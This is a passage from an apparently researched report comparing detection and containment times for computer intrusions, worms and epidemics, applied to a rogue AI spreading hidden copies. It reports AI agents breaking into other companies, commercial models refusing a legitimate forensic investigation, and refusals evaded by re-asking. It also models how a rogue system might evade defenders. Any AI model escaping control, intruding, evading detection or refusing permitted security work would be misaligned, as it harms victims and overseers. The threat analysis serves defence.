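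Victims seem to find intrusions sooner when someone is watching continuously. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) shows large differences between Mandiant's median and those of other firms. The security firm Sophos reported a median of 11.5 days for attacks without ransomware when it was called in only for the emergency, but one day when it already monitored the customer's systems. The two groups of customers probably differ in other ways, since a company that pays for constant monitoring is likely to take security more seriously. The gap still fits the AI incidents of 2026, in which the delay depended heavily on whether anyone was looking.

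The best-hidden intruders can stay undetected for longer than the median. In 2025, Mandiant's median was 122 days for espionage, and the same for cases in which North Koreans had taken remote IT jobs under false identities. Break-ins with a malicious program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. These attackers favour routers and similar equipment that can't run ordinary security software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they can no longer see how it got in or everything it did.

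Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then pass their access to another group. The median time before this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the two groups now often prepare it in advance. A company could detect intruders twice as fast as in 2022 and still have less time to act before a more dangerous group arrives.

### Would this experience apply to an adversary that adapts?

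Optimists about rogue AI point out that society recovered from each of these worms. Owners eventually patched their machines, Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default in 2004, and Maersk was running again within weeks. Pessimists reply that WannaCry happened to contain an off switch, that one engineer exposed the XZ backdoor out of curiosity, and that Conficker never completely disappeared. The strength of each argument depends on why the defenders succeeded.

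Several worms failed because of their own programming. Code Red stopped spreading on a built-in timer, and WannaCry shut down if a certain web address was registered, which anyone could do. A capable AI system might detect the response and adapt, which neither worm could do, so these cases offer little reassurance. Patching should carry over better to AI systems because no intruder can use a flaw that has been fixed. But NotPetya got into patched machines with stolen passwords, and an adaptive AI system could also look for another way in.

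Conficker comes closest to an adaptive worm, because people kept rewriting it. Defenders could keep up partly because each new version took weeks to produce, which gave them time to persuade registries in more than a hundred countries to cooperate. If an AI system could produce a new version in an hour, such negotiations would be far too slow. But it would still have to deliver each version to its copies, and every delivery would give defenders another chance to find the copies or block the channel.

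The discovery of XZ's hidden entrance depended less on luck than it seems, because many engineers besides Freund might have noticed the same delay. If 1,000 people each had a 1 in 500 chance of investigating it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. But this result depends on the intruder leaving something odd to notice. If better programming had cut each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the chance of discovery would have been about 10%. An AI system trained on public documents would have access to detailed accounts of what gave earlier intruders away. Nobody knows how many hidden entrances as good as XZ's have gone unnoticed, so we cannot infer from its discovery how often such attempts fail.

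Staying hidden limits what an intruder can do. Volt Typhoon kept its access for years partly because it did so little with it, and using that access to cut off power or water would have exposed the group. This supports the optimists if a rogue system needs a long period of visible activity to do serious harm. It is less reassuring if the system can prepare quietly and then act all at once, as NotPetya's creators did, because defenders must then find it while it is still preparing. In 2002, Staniford and colleagues described a slow worm that would spread quietly by hiding its copies in normal traffic between machines. They calculated that it could arguably reach more than ten million computers, though nobody had built one.

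Conficker's long survival is the hardest part of the record to apply to AI. A million infected machines did little because they needed instructions from creators who had lost control of them. A copy of a model with its own weights and hardware would not need instructions from anyone. But Conficker survived on old personal computers that nobody was checking, and the largest models can't run on those. The closest AI equivalent would be a small public model on neglected hardware, which would be hard to remove completely but much less able to adapt.

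## What do epidemics and biological attacks show about response times?

SARS spread for nearly four months before the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert, and health services still contained it. COVID-19 was detected after at most about eleven weeks, but it became a pandemic. Much of the difference comes from how far each disease could spread before infected people looked ill. Detection time can't explain it, since COVID-19 was detected sooner.

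### Four outbreaks

| Outbreak | First infection, as now estimated | First recognition | International alert | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | Usually put at 16 November 2002 | January 2003, by doctors in southern China | 12 March 2003 | About 8,100 cases and 800 deaths; contained by July 2003 |
| Ebola in West Africa | Shortly before 2 December 2013, or later that month | 24 January 2014, mistaken for cholera; identified in March | 23 March 2014; emergency declared on 8 August | 28,652 cases and 11,325 deaths; over by June 2016 |
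| COVID-19 | Mid-October to mid-November 2019 | Late December 2019 | 31 December 2019; emergency declared on 30 January 2020 | A pandemic with at least 7 million deaths |
| H5N1 bird flu in US dairy cattle | Probably December 2023 | February 2024, as an unknown illness; identified on 25 March | 1 April 2024, when the US reported a human case to the WHO | More than 1,000 herds infected |

Nobody observed these first infections, so researchers usually estimate their dates by comparing virus genomes and working backwards, assuming that mutations build up at a steady rate. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar, Worobey and colleagues, 2021) combined this method with simulated epidemics to get the range for COVID-19. *Dating first cases of COVID-19* (Roberts, Rossman and Jarić, 2021) used a different method and put the most likely date at 17 November. Published estimates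 for SARS range from August to December 2002. Simulations in *Non-Molecular-Clock-Like Evolution following Viral Origins in Homo sapiens* suggest that the steady-rate assumption can place a first infection about 45 days too early, because a virus changes unusually fast just after it enters people. If that applied to COVID-19, its lag would be shorter than the table implies.

West Africa's Ebola epidemic began with a small boy in the Guinean village of Meliandou. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* gives 2 December 2013 as the day he fell ill, although a second investigation dated his death to the end of the month. According to *Understanding Ebola*, the head of the village health post reported five cases of severe and rapidly fatal diarrhoea on 24 January. Officials investigated and decided the disease was cholera, which was common in the area, and bacteria in the patients' samples seemed to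 confirm this. A week later, one of the boy's relatives carried the virus to the capital. Nobody identified the virus as Ebola until March, more than three months after the boy fell ill.

The delay continued after the disease was identified. The WHO announced the outbreak with 49 confirmed cases but took another 138 days to declare an international emergency. *Ebola Viral Disease Outbreak* (Dixon and Schafer, 2014) reported 528 cases by 18 June, so the reported total had doubled about every 25 days on average since the announcement. That is slow enough for people to respond in time, and Ebola patients rarely infect anyone before they are visibly ill. But for those months too few people acted on what everybody knew by then. Similarly, OpenAI's responders on 27 June 2026 understood what their agents were doing but let the test continue.

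When H5N1 spread among US dairy cattle, farmers noticed the illness before anyone had identified the virus. In February 2024, farms in Texas, New Mexico and Kansas reported cows that were eating less and giving thick, discoloured milk. *A mathematical model of H5N1 influenza transmission in US dairy cattle* notes that nobody had found this type of flu spreading among US cattle before, which helps explain why laboratories took until late March to confirm it. *mGem*, a short review, counts more than 800 infected herds in 16 states and at least 58 human cases by December 2024. These totals include only infections that were tested for. One model cited in *Adaptation and Outbreak of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Dairy Cattle* estimates that about 4,000 herds had caught the virus when official figures showed about 1,000.

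### When isolating the sick is enough

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. Cases increase when R is above 1 and decrease when it is below 1. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) examines when health services could bring R below 1 without a vaccine or treatment, just by isolating people who have symptoms. This depends on θ (theta), the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never develop any.

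Suppose health workers isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear. This prevents all of the infections that the patient would have caused afterwards, but none of the earlier ones. Each case therefore still infects

R × θ

other people, and the outbreak shrinks only if this number is below 1. An infected person must, on average, infect fewer than one other person before looking ill.

For SARS, Fraser and colleagues used an R of 2 to 4, based on the outbreak in Hong Kong, and estimated that θ was below 11%. Even the highest values give 4 × 0.11 = 0.44, so isolation alone could end the outbreak. Another group's range for R went up to about 7, which would still give only 0.77. There was time to get SARS patients into hospital because they released the most virus five to ten days after falling ill. Hong Kong needed that time, since delays of two days or more before admission persisted throughout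 the outbreak.

COVID-19 was much harder to control by isolating patients. *Global strategies and effectiveness for COVID-19 prevention through contact tracing* lists an early model that used values of 2.5 and 3.5 for R. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* uses a central estimate of 48% for the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms, with a range of 38% to 53%. At the central estimate, each patient would infect an average of 2.5 × 0.48 = 1.2 or 3.5 × 0.48 = 1.7 people before showing symptoms, so the epidemic would have kept growing even if every patient had been isolated as soon as symptoms began.

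Those figures leave out people who never develop symptoms. The same paper assumes that these people account for 45% of infections and are half as infectious as others, so they would cause about 29% of transmission. If 48% of the remaining transmission happens before symptoms appear, θ rises to about 63% and R × θ to between 1.6 and 2.2.

| Disease | R | θ | R × θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | Under 11% | Under 0.44 |
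| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 0–2 |
| COVID-19, counting only transmission before symptoms | 2.5–3.5 | 38–53% | 0.95–1.9 |
| HIV | 1–5 | Over 80% | 0.8–5 |

In practice, isolation prevents only a share ε of the infections that would happen after symptoms appear, so each case infects R × (1 − ε + εθ) others. For SARS, with θ at 11% and R at its upper estimate of 4, isolation that is 90% effective lowers this number to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. If isolation is only 75% effective, the number is 1.3 and the outbreak grows. SARS was controllable, but if R was that high, a mediocre response would not have contained it.

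Health workers can do better than the condition R × θ < 1 suggests by tracing a patient's contacts and quarantining them before they fall ill. Fraser and colleagues calculated that tracing could reduce transmission up to fourfold further when isolation was already very effective. But *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a COVID-19 model in which, for R above 2.5, tracing and isolation succeeded only if less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms. That threshold is far stricter than R × θ < 1, partly because delays in isolating patients also affected the result.

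The value of θ also changes during an epidemic. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* points out that when hospitals isolate the sick more quickly, a growing share of the remaining infections comes from people with few symptoms. Multiplying a θ from the middle of an epidemic by an R from the beginning can therefore make a disease look harder to control than it was. Some of the COVID-19 estimates may have this problem, which makes the results near 1 uncertain. The SARS result is much further from 1.

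### What this implies for hidden spread of an AI system

For a rogue AI system, R would be the number of further copies each copy starts, and θ the share of those it starts before defenders find it and shut it down. Suppose each copy starts four others, evenly spaced over four weeks. If defenders find and remove each copy after a week, it has had time to start one, so R × θ is 1 and the population stays level. Finding copies after three days would make the population shrink. But if each copy could start four others in a day, defenders would have to remove it within six hours to keep the population from growing.

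A threat can therefore be easy to notice and still hard to contain. Fraser and colleagues count any delay before isolation as part of θ, because infections during the delay add to the spread just as those before the first symptom do. By this measure, the Slammer worm had a θ of nearly 1. People noticed it within minutes, but nearly all of its spread came before anyone could block it.

The condition also assumes that doctors already know which symptoms to look for. Guinea's health workers saw Ebola patients in January but did not recognise the disease until March, so until then nobody was isolating patients as Ebola cases. A new kind of rogue AI system would pose the same problem the first time it appeared. After that, defenders could look for the same traces elsewhere.

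The analogy fails mainly because a pathogen cannot plan or watch the people trying to contain it. The SARS virus could not respond to hospital isolation by spreading earlier in an illness. Natural selection can favour variants that spread before symptoms, but only once the right mutations occur. A capable AI system could change its behaviour the same day a countermeasure began. It could also finish copying itself before doing anything suspicious, which would push θ close to 1. Fraser and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the first few hundred cases of a new disease, but the first few hundred copies of an adaptive system might reveal little about how later copies would behave.

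HIV is the closest natural example of this pattern, since people can carry and transmit it for years without symptoms. Fraser and colleagues concluded that isolation and contact tracing would have done little to control the early stages of its spread. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, decades after the virus began infecting people. HIV is the best epidemiological support for the pessimists, because it reflects how a slow spreader with a high θ can reach millions of people before anyone knows it exists.

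Some other differences favour the defenders of computers. A copy of a large model needs a server that someone has to rent or steal, whereas a virus spreads without anyone having to obtain hosts for it. Defenders can also search for silent infections instead of waiting for symptoms. *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus* reports that routine testing of US milk in December 2025 found H5N1 in a Wisconsin herd in which no cow was ill and milk production had not fallen. The test still came several weeks after infection. A cloud company could do something similar by regularly inspecting its own machines for unexplained models, so it would not have to rely on customers to notice a problem.

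### Recognising a deliberate or concealed release

People can identify a disease quickly and still take years to establish where it came from. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Local doctors identified anthrax within about ten days. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials publicly questioned this explanation in 1980, but in 1988 a Soviet delegation visiting the United States persuaded some scientists there that it was plausible. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. In 1994, American and Russian researchers published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on a single day.

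The evidence for that map had existed since 1979, but the government that held it wanted to hide it. A company whose AI system had escaped might also hold most of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. The known cases of 2026 are more encouraging in this respect, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own agents within days of confirming them.

The perpetrators of a 1984 biological attack in Oregon concealed it for about a year. In September and October, 751 people in the town of The Dalles fell ill with salmonella after eating at local restaurants. Members of a nearby religious commune had contaminated the food to see whether they could keep voters at home during a county election. Health officials soon identified the disease and the restaurants involved. They considered a deliberate attack but thought it unlikely, because nobody had claimed responsibility and there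 was hardly any precedent, and they officially blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. A congressman accused the commune in February 1985, to little effect. The attack came to light that September, when the commune's leader fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them, and investigators then found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory.

The Oregon investigators worked competently but still reached the wrong answer, because an ordinary explanation was available and far more common than a deliberate attack. Security staff who dismissed the idea of a rogue AI would likewise usually be right, but they would miss a real one.

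The anthrax letters of 2001 contained written threats, and people recognised the attack much sooner. The first letters were postmarked 18 September. Several people developed skin infections later that month, but their doctors did not recognise anthrax. Doctors in Florida diagnosed a case of anthrax in the lungs on 4 October, and officials at first suggested that the patient might have caught it outdoors. By the middle of the month, investigators had found contaminated letters, and nobody doubted that the attack was deliberate. It made 22 people ill, five of whom died.

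Finding the sender took far longer. The FBI spent years investigating one scientist, whom the government later cleared and compensated. In 2008 it concluded that a second scientist, Bruce Ivins, was responsible, but he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. An expert panel reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

Without waiting for any of this, doctors offered antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have been exposed, and officials closed contaminated buildings within days. An organization attacked by a rogue AI could likewise disconnect its own machines before anyone knew whose AI it was.

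### Targets for a faster response

The slow responses to Ebola and COVID-19 led health agencies to set deadlines. According to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, Frieden and others proposed the 7-1-7 target in 2021: detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the authorities within one day of detection, and complete the first response measures within seven days of notification. These measures include an initial investigation and an analysis of how the disease is spreading. The WHO has since adopted the target in its programme of work.

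*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* applied this standard to past events in five countries. Detection took a median of six days, notification less than a day and the early response eight days. These medians are close to the target, but only a minority of events met all three deadlines, because many took more than seven days to detect and an event that met one deadline could easily miss another. Delays were most common at local level, including in health facilities. The study included only events that somebody eventually detected and recorded, so its medians have the same bias as the data on AI incidents.

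In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the seven-day target was missed by more than three months. OpenAI would also have missed it, taking 11.5 days from the renewed internet access in July 2026, while Hugging Face's response would have met it easily. Meeting 7-1-7 in full can still take 15 days. In that time, a disease that doubles every five days would grow eightfold, which health services may be able to handle. The target would be far too slow for anything that doubles several times a day.

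A second target, backed by the G7 countries in 2021, is to have vaccines ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. *Lessons learned 1 year after SARS-CoV-2 emergence leading to COVID-19 pandemic* records that Chinese scientists released a draft genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months later. No earlier vaccine for a new disease had been developed nearly as fast. A vaccine ready 100 days after the genome's release would have arrived on 19 April 2020, when the world already had more than two million confirmed cases but the great majority of deaths were still to come.

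Optimists can reasonably take this as evidence that a response can be worth making even if it fails to contain a threat at the start. Vaccines saved millions of lives after containment had failed. But they worked because the virus left nearly everyone alive and able to work, and did not interfere with the laboratories. Once a vaccine was authorised, it also still had to reach people, just as the Code Red patch still had to be installed after its release. It took roughly another year for half of the world's population to be fully vaccinated.

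### Looking for diseases nobody has listed

Most tests look for a particular pathogen, so they miss one that nobody expects. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software looks for anything that resembles a threat. Sequencing wastewater this way can cover a whole city without waiting for anybody to see a doctor.

Its weakness is that a respiratory virus makes up a tiny part of sewage. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues) estimates the cost of detecting a virus by the time it has infected a given share of the population. It counts a virus as detected once 100 fragments of it have appeared. The ranges below are annual costs for one site and reflect differences between earlier studies' samples and methods.

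| Type of virus | Detection by 1% infected | Detection by 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, a stomach virus | $52,200–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.91 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus | $144,000–$11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, with sampling enriched for known respiratory viruses | $69,100–$101,000 | $69,100–$287,000 |

In a city of a million people, 1% is 10,000 infections and 0.01% is 100. Detecting a virus at 100 infections instead of 10,000 gains about 6.6 doublings, or 33 days if cases double every five days. With the most favourable of the earlier data, detecting it that early raises the annual cost from $144,000 to $1.98 million. Enrichment is far cheaper, but it selects viruses that are already on a list and may make the test less sensitive to unexpected ones. It is therefore weakest against the pathogens it would matter most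 to detect, because someone designing a pathogen to escape notice would try to keep it off such lists.

Laboratory time adds to the lag. SecureBio (2026), a US research organisation, reported in March that its network's fastest result, a measles detection, came seven days after the sample was taken. The network also detected what was apparently a single measles infection in an area of more than a million people, though SecureBio does not know how many other cases it missed. In August, SecureBio's *building a three day early warning* reported that the usual time was still 14 days and announced a grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut it to three. If cases double every five days, an outbreak grows about sevenfold in 14 days but only about one and a half times in three. The network's coverage is also limited. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United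 States* describes 27 sites serving 13 million people, about 4% of the US population.

Choosing the right place to look can help as much as faster processing. Reddy, Tsui and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring*, simulated the arrival in England and Wales of a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. Testing aircraft wastewater detected the virus 22 to 26 days earlier than testing intensive care patients, when there were about 22 to 43 times fewer cases. These results come from a model, and no such system has yet been the first to detect a new pandemic.

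The advantage also depends on the disease. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima et al., 2026) compared environmental sampling with wearable sensors and with waiting for people to report symptoms. Environmental sampling improved detection most for a virus like SARS-CoV-2. It helped less when few infections were silent or when the disease spread very easily. Searching without waiting for symptoms is therefore most useful when θ is high, which is also when isolating the sick works worst.

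An early result helps only if somebody is ready to use it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) imagines software flagging an unfamiliar respiratory virus in the wastewater of three large cities, with the data available within 24 hours. Officials would then have to decide whether it was contamination, harmless background or the start of a pandemic, and which of them had the authority to respond. The laboratory times above do not include the time needed for those decisions.

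## Do attackers or defenders have the advantage?

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given effort by an attacker. Armies traditionally assume that an invader needs about three soldiers for every defender. In computer security, most people believe that attacking is easier, but Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found no consensus in the literature. He collected nine arguments for each side, considered how better AI would affect each one, and concluded that no single answer covers them all. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, disputed the common view by estimating that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

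These arguments were mostly about human attackers, and some of them change when the attacker is a rogue AI.

### What favours the attacker

An attacker needs to succeed only once and can fail many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But failed attempts can expose the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%, even with unlimited attempts.

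The 17% figure is closer to the truth for an AI running on its developer's hardware, because the developer can stop the model after a single detection. A system with independent copies elsewhere would lose only some of them. Lohn adds that an attacker that wants to stay inside a network has to keep succeeding, since defenders may repeatedly find and remove it.

Most attacks also have to get past several defences, and speed matters at each one. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models this using λ, the rate at which defenders detect an attacker, and τ, the time the attacker needs to overcome each defence. If detection is equally likely at every moment, the attacker's chance of passing n defences unseen is e^(−nλτ). With five defences and λτ = 1, that is about 1 in 150. An attacker working twice as fast would halve λτ and have a chance of about 1 in 12, and defenders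 would need ten defences to bring it back to 1 in 150. Defenders can also slow attackers down by limiting file transfers, locking accounts after wrong passwords and requiring a person's approval for risky actions. Attackers often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alerts, so being able to work faster may help them less than the formula suggests.

A rogue AI can ignore laws and company policies, while defenders need permission to wipe a computer or buy a new security tool, and the law mostly forbids companies from hacking their attackers in return. Lohn nevertheless counts the attacker's illegitimacy as an advantage for defenders, because they can ask the police for help and share what they know openly, and because any bank or cloud company that recognises a rogue AI has good reason to cut it off.

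An AI agent also works through nights and weekends. Automated monitoring does too, so this is mainly an advantage over the people who have to act on an alert. Unlike large companies, small ones usually can't pay for staff around the clock. Lohn therefore expects small organisations to benefit greatly if AI becomes reliable enough to investigate and respond to alerts by itself.

How freely an attacker can choose its target depends on what it is trying to get. A rogue system seeking money or processors could attack whichever of thousands of organisations had the weakest defences. If it were trying to steal the weights of a particular model, it would have to break into the company that held them, which should be much better protected.

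### What favours the defender

Defenders have far more compute than a rogue AI is likely to obtain, and they can use it directly on the systems that hold the evidence. Lohn points out that a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of its own software for flaws. An intruder would risk discovery by running the scan on the victim's machine or sending the gigabyte elsewhere. Defenders lose this advantage of access when the software is public, because the attacker can search for flaws unnoticed on its own hardware.

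Defenders also far outnumber attackers, and they share what they learn. Once one victim publishes the details of an attack, security software everywhere can start blocking it. If a rogue AI's copies all used the same technique, that technique could stop working for all of them at once.

Defenders can read their own source code, decide which programs may run and record everything that happens on their machines. These abilities help only if defenders use them. Anthropic, for example, held the records of Claude's break-ins for months without reading them. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once led hacking operations at the US National Security Agency, as saying that his team took the time to know a network better than the people who had designed it.

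A rogue AI could also start on the defender's side. A company that uses an agent to write its code or monitor its network gives the agent access to the source code and the logs, and pays for its compute. If that agent went rogue, it would already have most of the advantages in this list. Lohn warns that even when a defensive AI has not gone rogue, an attacker might trick it into making harmful changes to the network it protects.

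### Why more investment could help attackers first and defenders later

Improvements in AI help both attackers and defenders find flaws, but *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that these gains don't cancel out. While both sides' resources are small, growth helps the attacker exploit gaps. Once those resources are large enough for the defender to cover everything, further growth helps the defender. For example, a wall along half a country's border does little because invaders will go around it. Doubling the wall's length closes the gap and makes it far more than twice as useful.

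Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to zero-days, the flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose that a system has 100 flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each find a share p of them independently. The attacker finds 100·p flaws. The defender has missed a share 1 − p of those, so the number that only the attacker knows is

100 × p × (1 − p).

| Share that each side finds | Attacker finds | Defender finds the same flaw | Only the attacker knows |
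|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | 1 |

Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and then they help the defender. But a single flaw may be enough for an attack. Even when each side finds 99% of the flaws, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed, and each side would have to find about 99.9% to lower that chance to 10%. Attacks that need several flaws in a row are harder; Stuxnet, for example, used four in Windows alone.

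The result also depends on attackers and defenders improving together. If, out of 100 flaws, the attacker finds 90 and the defender independently finds only 50, the attacker will on average have 45 that the defender missed. Defenders therefore benefit greatly from getting the best models before attackers do.

Assuming that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is pessimistic if both use similar AI tools, because similar tools may find the same flaws. If each side finds 50 of 100 flaws, and the defender finds 80% of the flaws the attacker finds, it misses 10 of them, compared with about 25 if the two sides search independently. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and AI lets them write software faster, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

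Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect every kind of conflict to come to favour the defender. In their analysis of missile attacks on a ship, growth probably keeps helping the attacker, since no realistic number of interceptors can block every path a missile could take. They leave attacks that deceive people, such as fraudulent emails, to future research. There may be no practical limit to the ways to deceive an employee, and if so, defenders could never guard against them all.

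*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the argument for a defender advantage assumes companies will spend money on defence, and that an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing.

### What slow patching does to the result

The 100-flaw example treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but the developer must still write a patch and every owner must install it. Mandiant estimated that attackers began exploiting the flaws they used in 2023 an average of five days after the release of a patch, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Verizon, the US telecoms company, reported in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Both figures predate the AI models of 2026, which have probably made exploitation faster.

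If the number of unpatched machines halves every 55 days, about 94% are still unpatched after five days. On those machines the attacker can use every flaw it has found, including the ones the defender has found too. With a share u of machines unpatched, the average number of usable flaws per machine is

100 × [p × (1 − p) + p² × u].

| Share that each side finds | All machines patched | 10% unpatched | 50% unpatched | 94% unpatched |
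|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 | 49 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 | 85 |

If at least half the machines are unpatched when the attack comes, the defender's advantage at high levels of investment disappears. Each improvement in finding flaws then helps the attacker, even if the defender finds just as many. To have half the machines patched within five days, owners would have to install patches 11 times as fast as they did in Verizon's figures. The calculation also favors defenders by ignoring that attackers can study a patch to learn about flaws they had missed in the old version.

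Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also tells them to disconnect old systems they can't patch or monitor. The advice is sensible for an office computer but hard to follow for a machine that controls a water supply.

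Owners have reasons to delay patches. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024, and a hospital may not be able to restart its computers whenever a patch appears. Lohn thinks AI could speed up patching more than it speeds up attackers, who are already fast. AI could test patches before installation and work through the backlog that human staff never finish. Cloud companies can also repair a service once for all its customers. The 55-day figure therefore reflects past practice, and organisations could improve on it considerably. But the calculation implies that they should speed up repairs before they speed up the search for flaws, or at least at the same time.

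### How well AI systems can attack

UK AISI measures AI systems' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the faster trend predicted. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cautions that these models solved nearly all of even the longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure them well.

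UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Zero Energy, the newest range, has much stronger protection and no planted way in.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
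| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open weights) | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

UK AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Starting without any login, the models had to obtain the main administrator's password data for the network's research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says they formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, rather than following a known method. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. Its fastest run took just over five hours, on a network that had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI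 models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Defenders can't rely on a rogue AI running short of compute when an attack costs $168. Fifteen hours is also far less than the two weeks that intruders typically went unnoticed in Mandiant's 2025 cases.

But Zero Energy had no defenders, human or AI, to respond to alerts from the automatic security software on its machines. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes UK AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". The test is therefore good evidence that these models can take over a protected network once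 they have a foothold, but weak evidence that they can get one.

The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Both points seem right, and they suggest the danger is greatest for organisations with ordinary networks that nobody monitors. UK AISI regards the results as a minimum, since larger budgets or better supporting software could improve them.

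Hacking abilities in the best closed models soon appear in models that attackers can download. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper, with a long attempt at a cyber range costing about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but UK AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

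Kimi K3 soon narrowed the gap. It completed The Last Ones once, a few months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it was much less consistent. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

### AI in defence, and the refusal problem

No equivalent series of tests shows how quickly AI is improving at defence. UK AISI says defenders have reported large advances in using recent models to find flaws, and it plans to add active defences to its ranges. Until it does, the best measurements cover only attack, and striking attack results can make defenders look weaker than they are.

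The Hugging Face attack is one of the few real cases that involved AI on both sides. The company used AI to detect and analyse the attack, but the commercial models it tried first refused the analysis because it required submitting large amounts of the attacker's real commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face completed the analysis in hours with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. This also kept the stolen passwords in the records within the company.

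Hugging Face complained that its attacker was "bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were bound by one. The attacker was a group of OpenAI agents running without some of their usual protections, so Hugging Face did face stricter limits on its use of AI than the agents did.

Hugging Face recommends that, before an emergency, organisations choose and test a model they can run themselves. It doesn't ask for the safeguards to be removed for everyone, which would help criminals as well as investigators. Providers could also approve trusted security teams in advance, giving them access to better models than the open ones, but smaller organisations might not get approval or think to ask for it. Attackers can download open-weight models too, and GLM-5.2, the one that let Hugging Face continue its investigation, was the most capable of them at hacking when UK AISI ran its tests in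 July.

### Defences that no intelligence can get past

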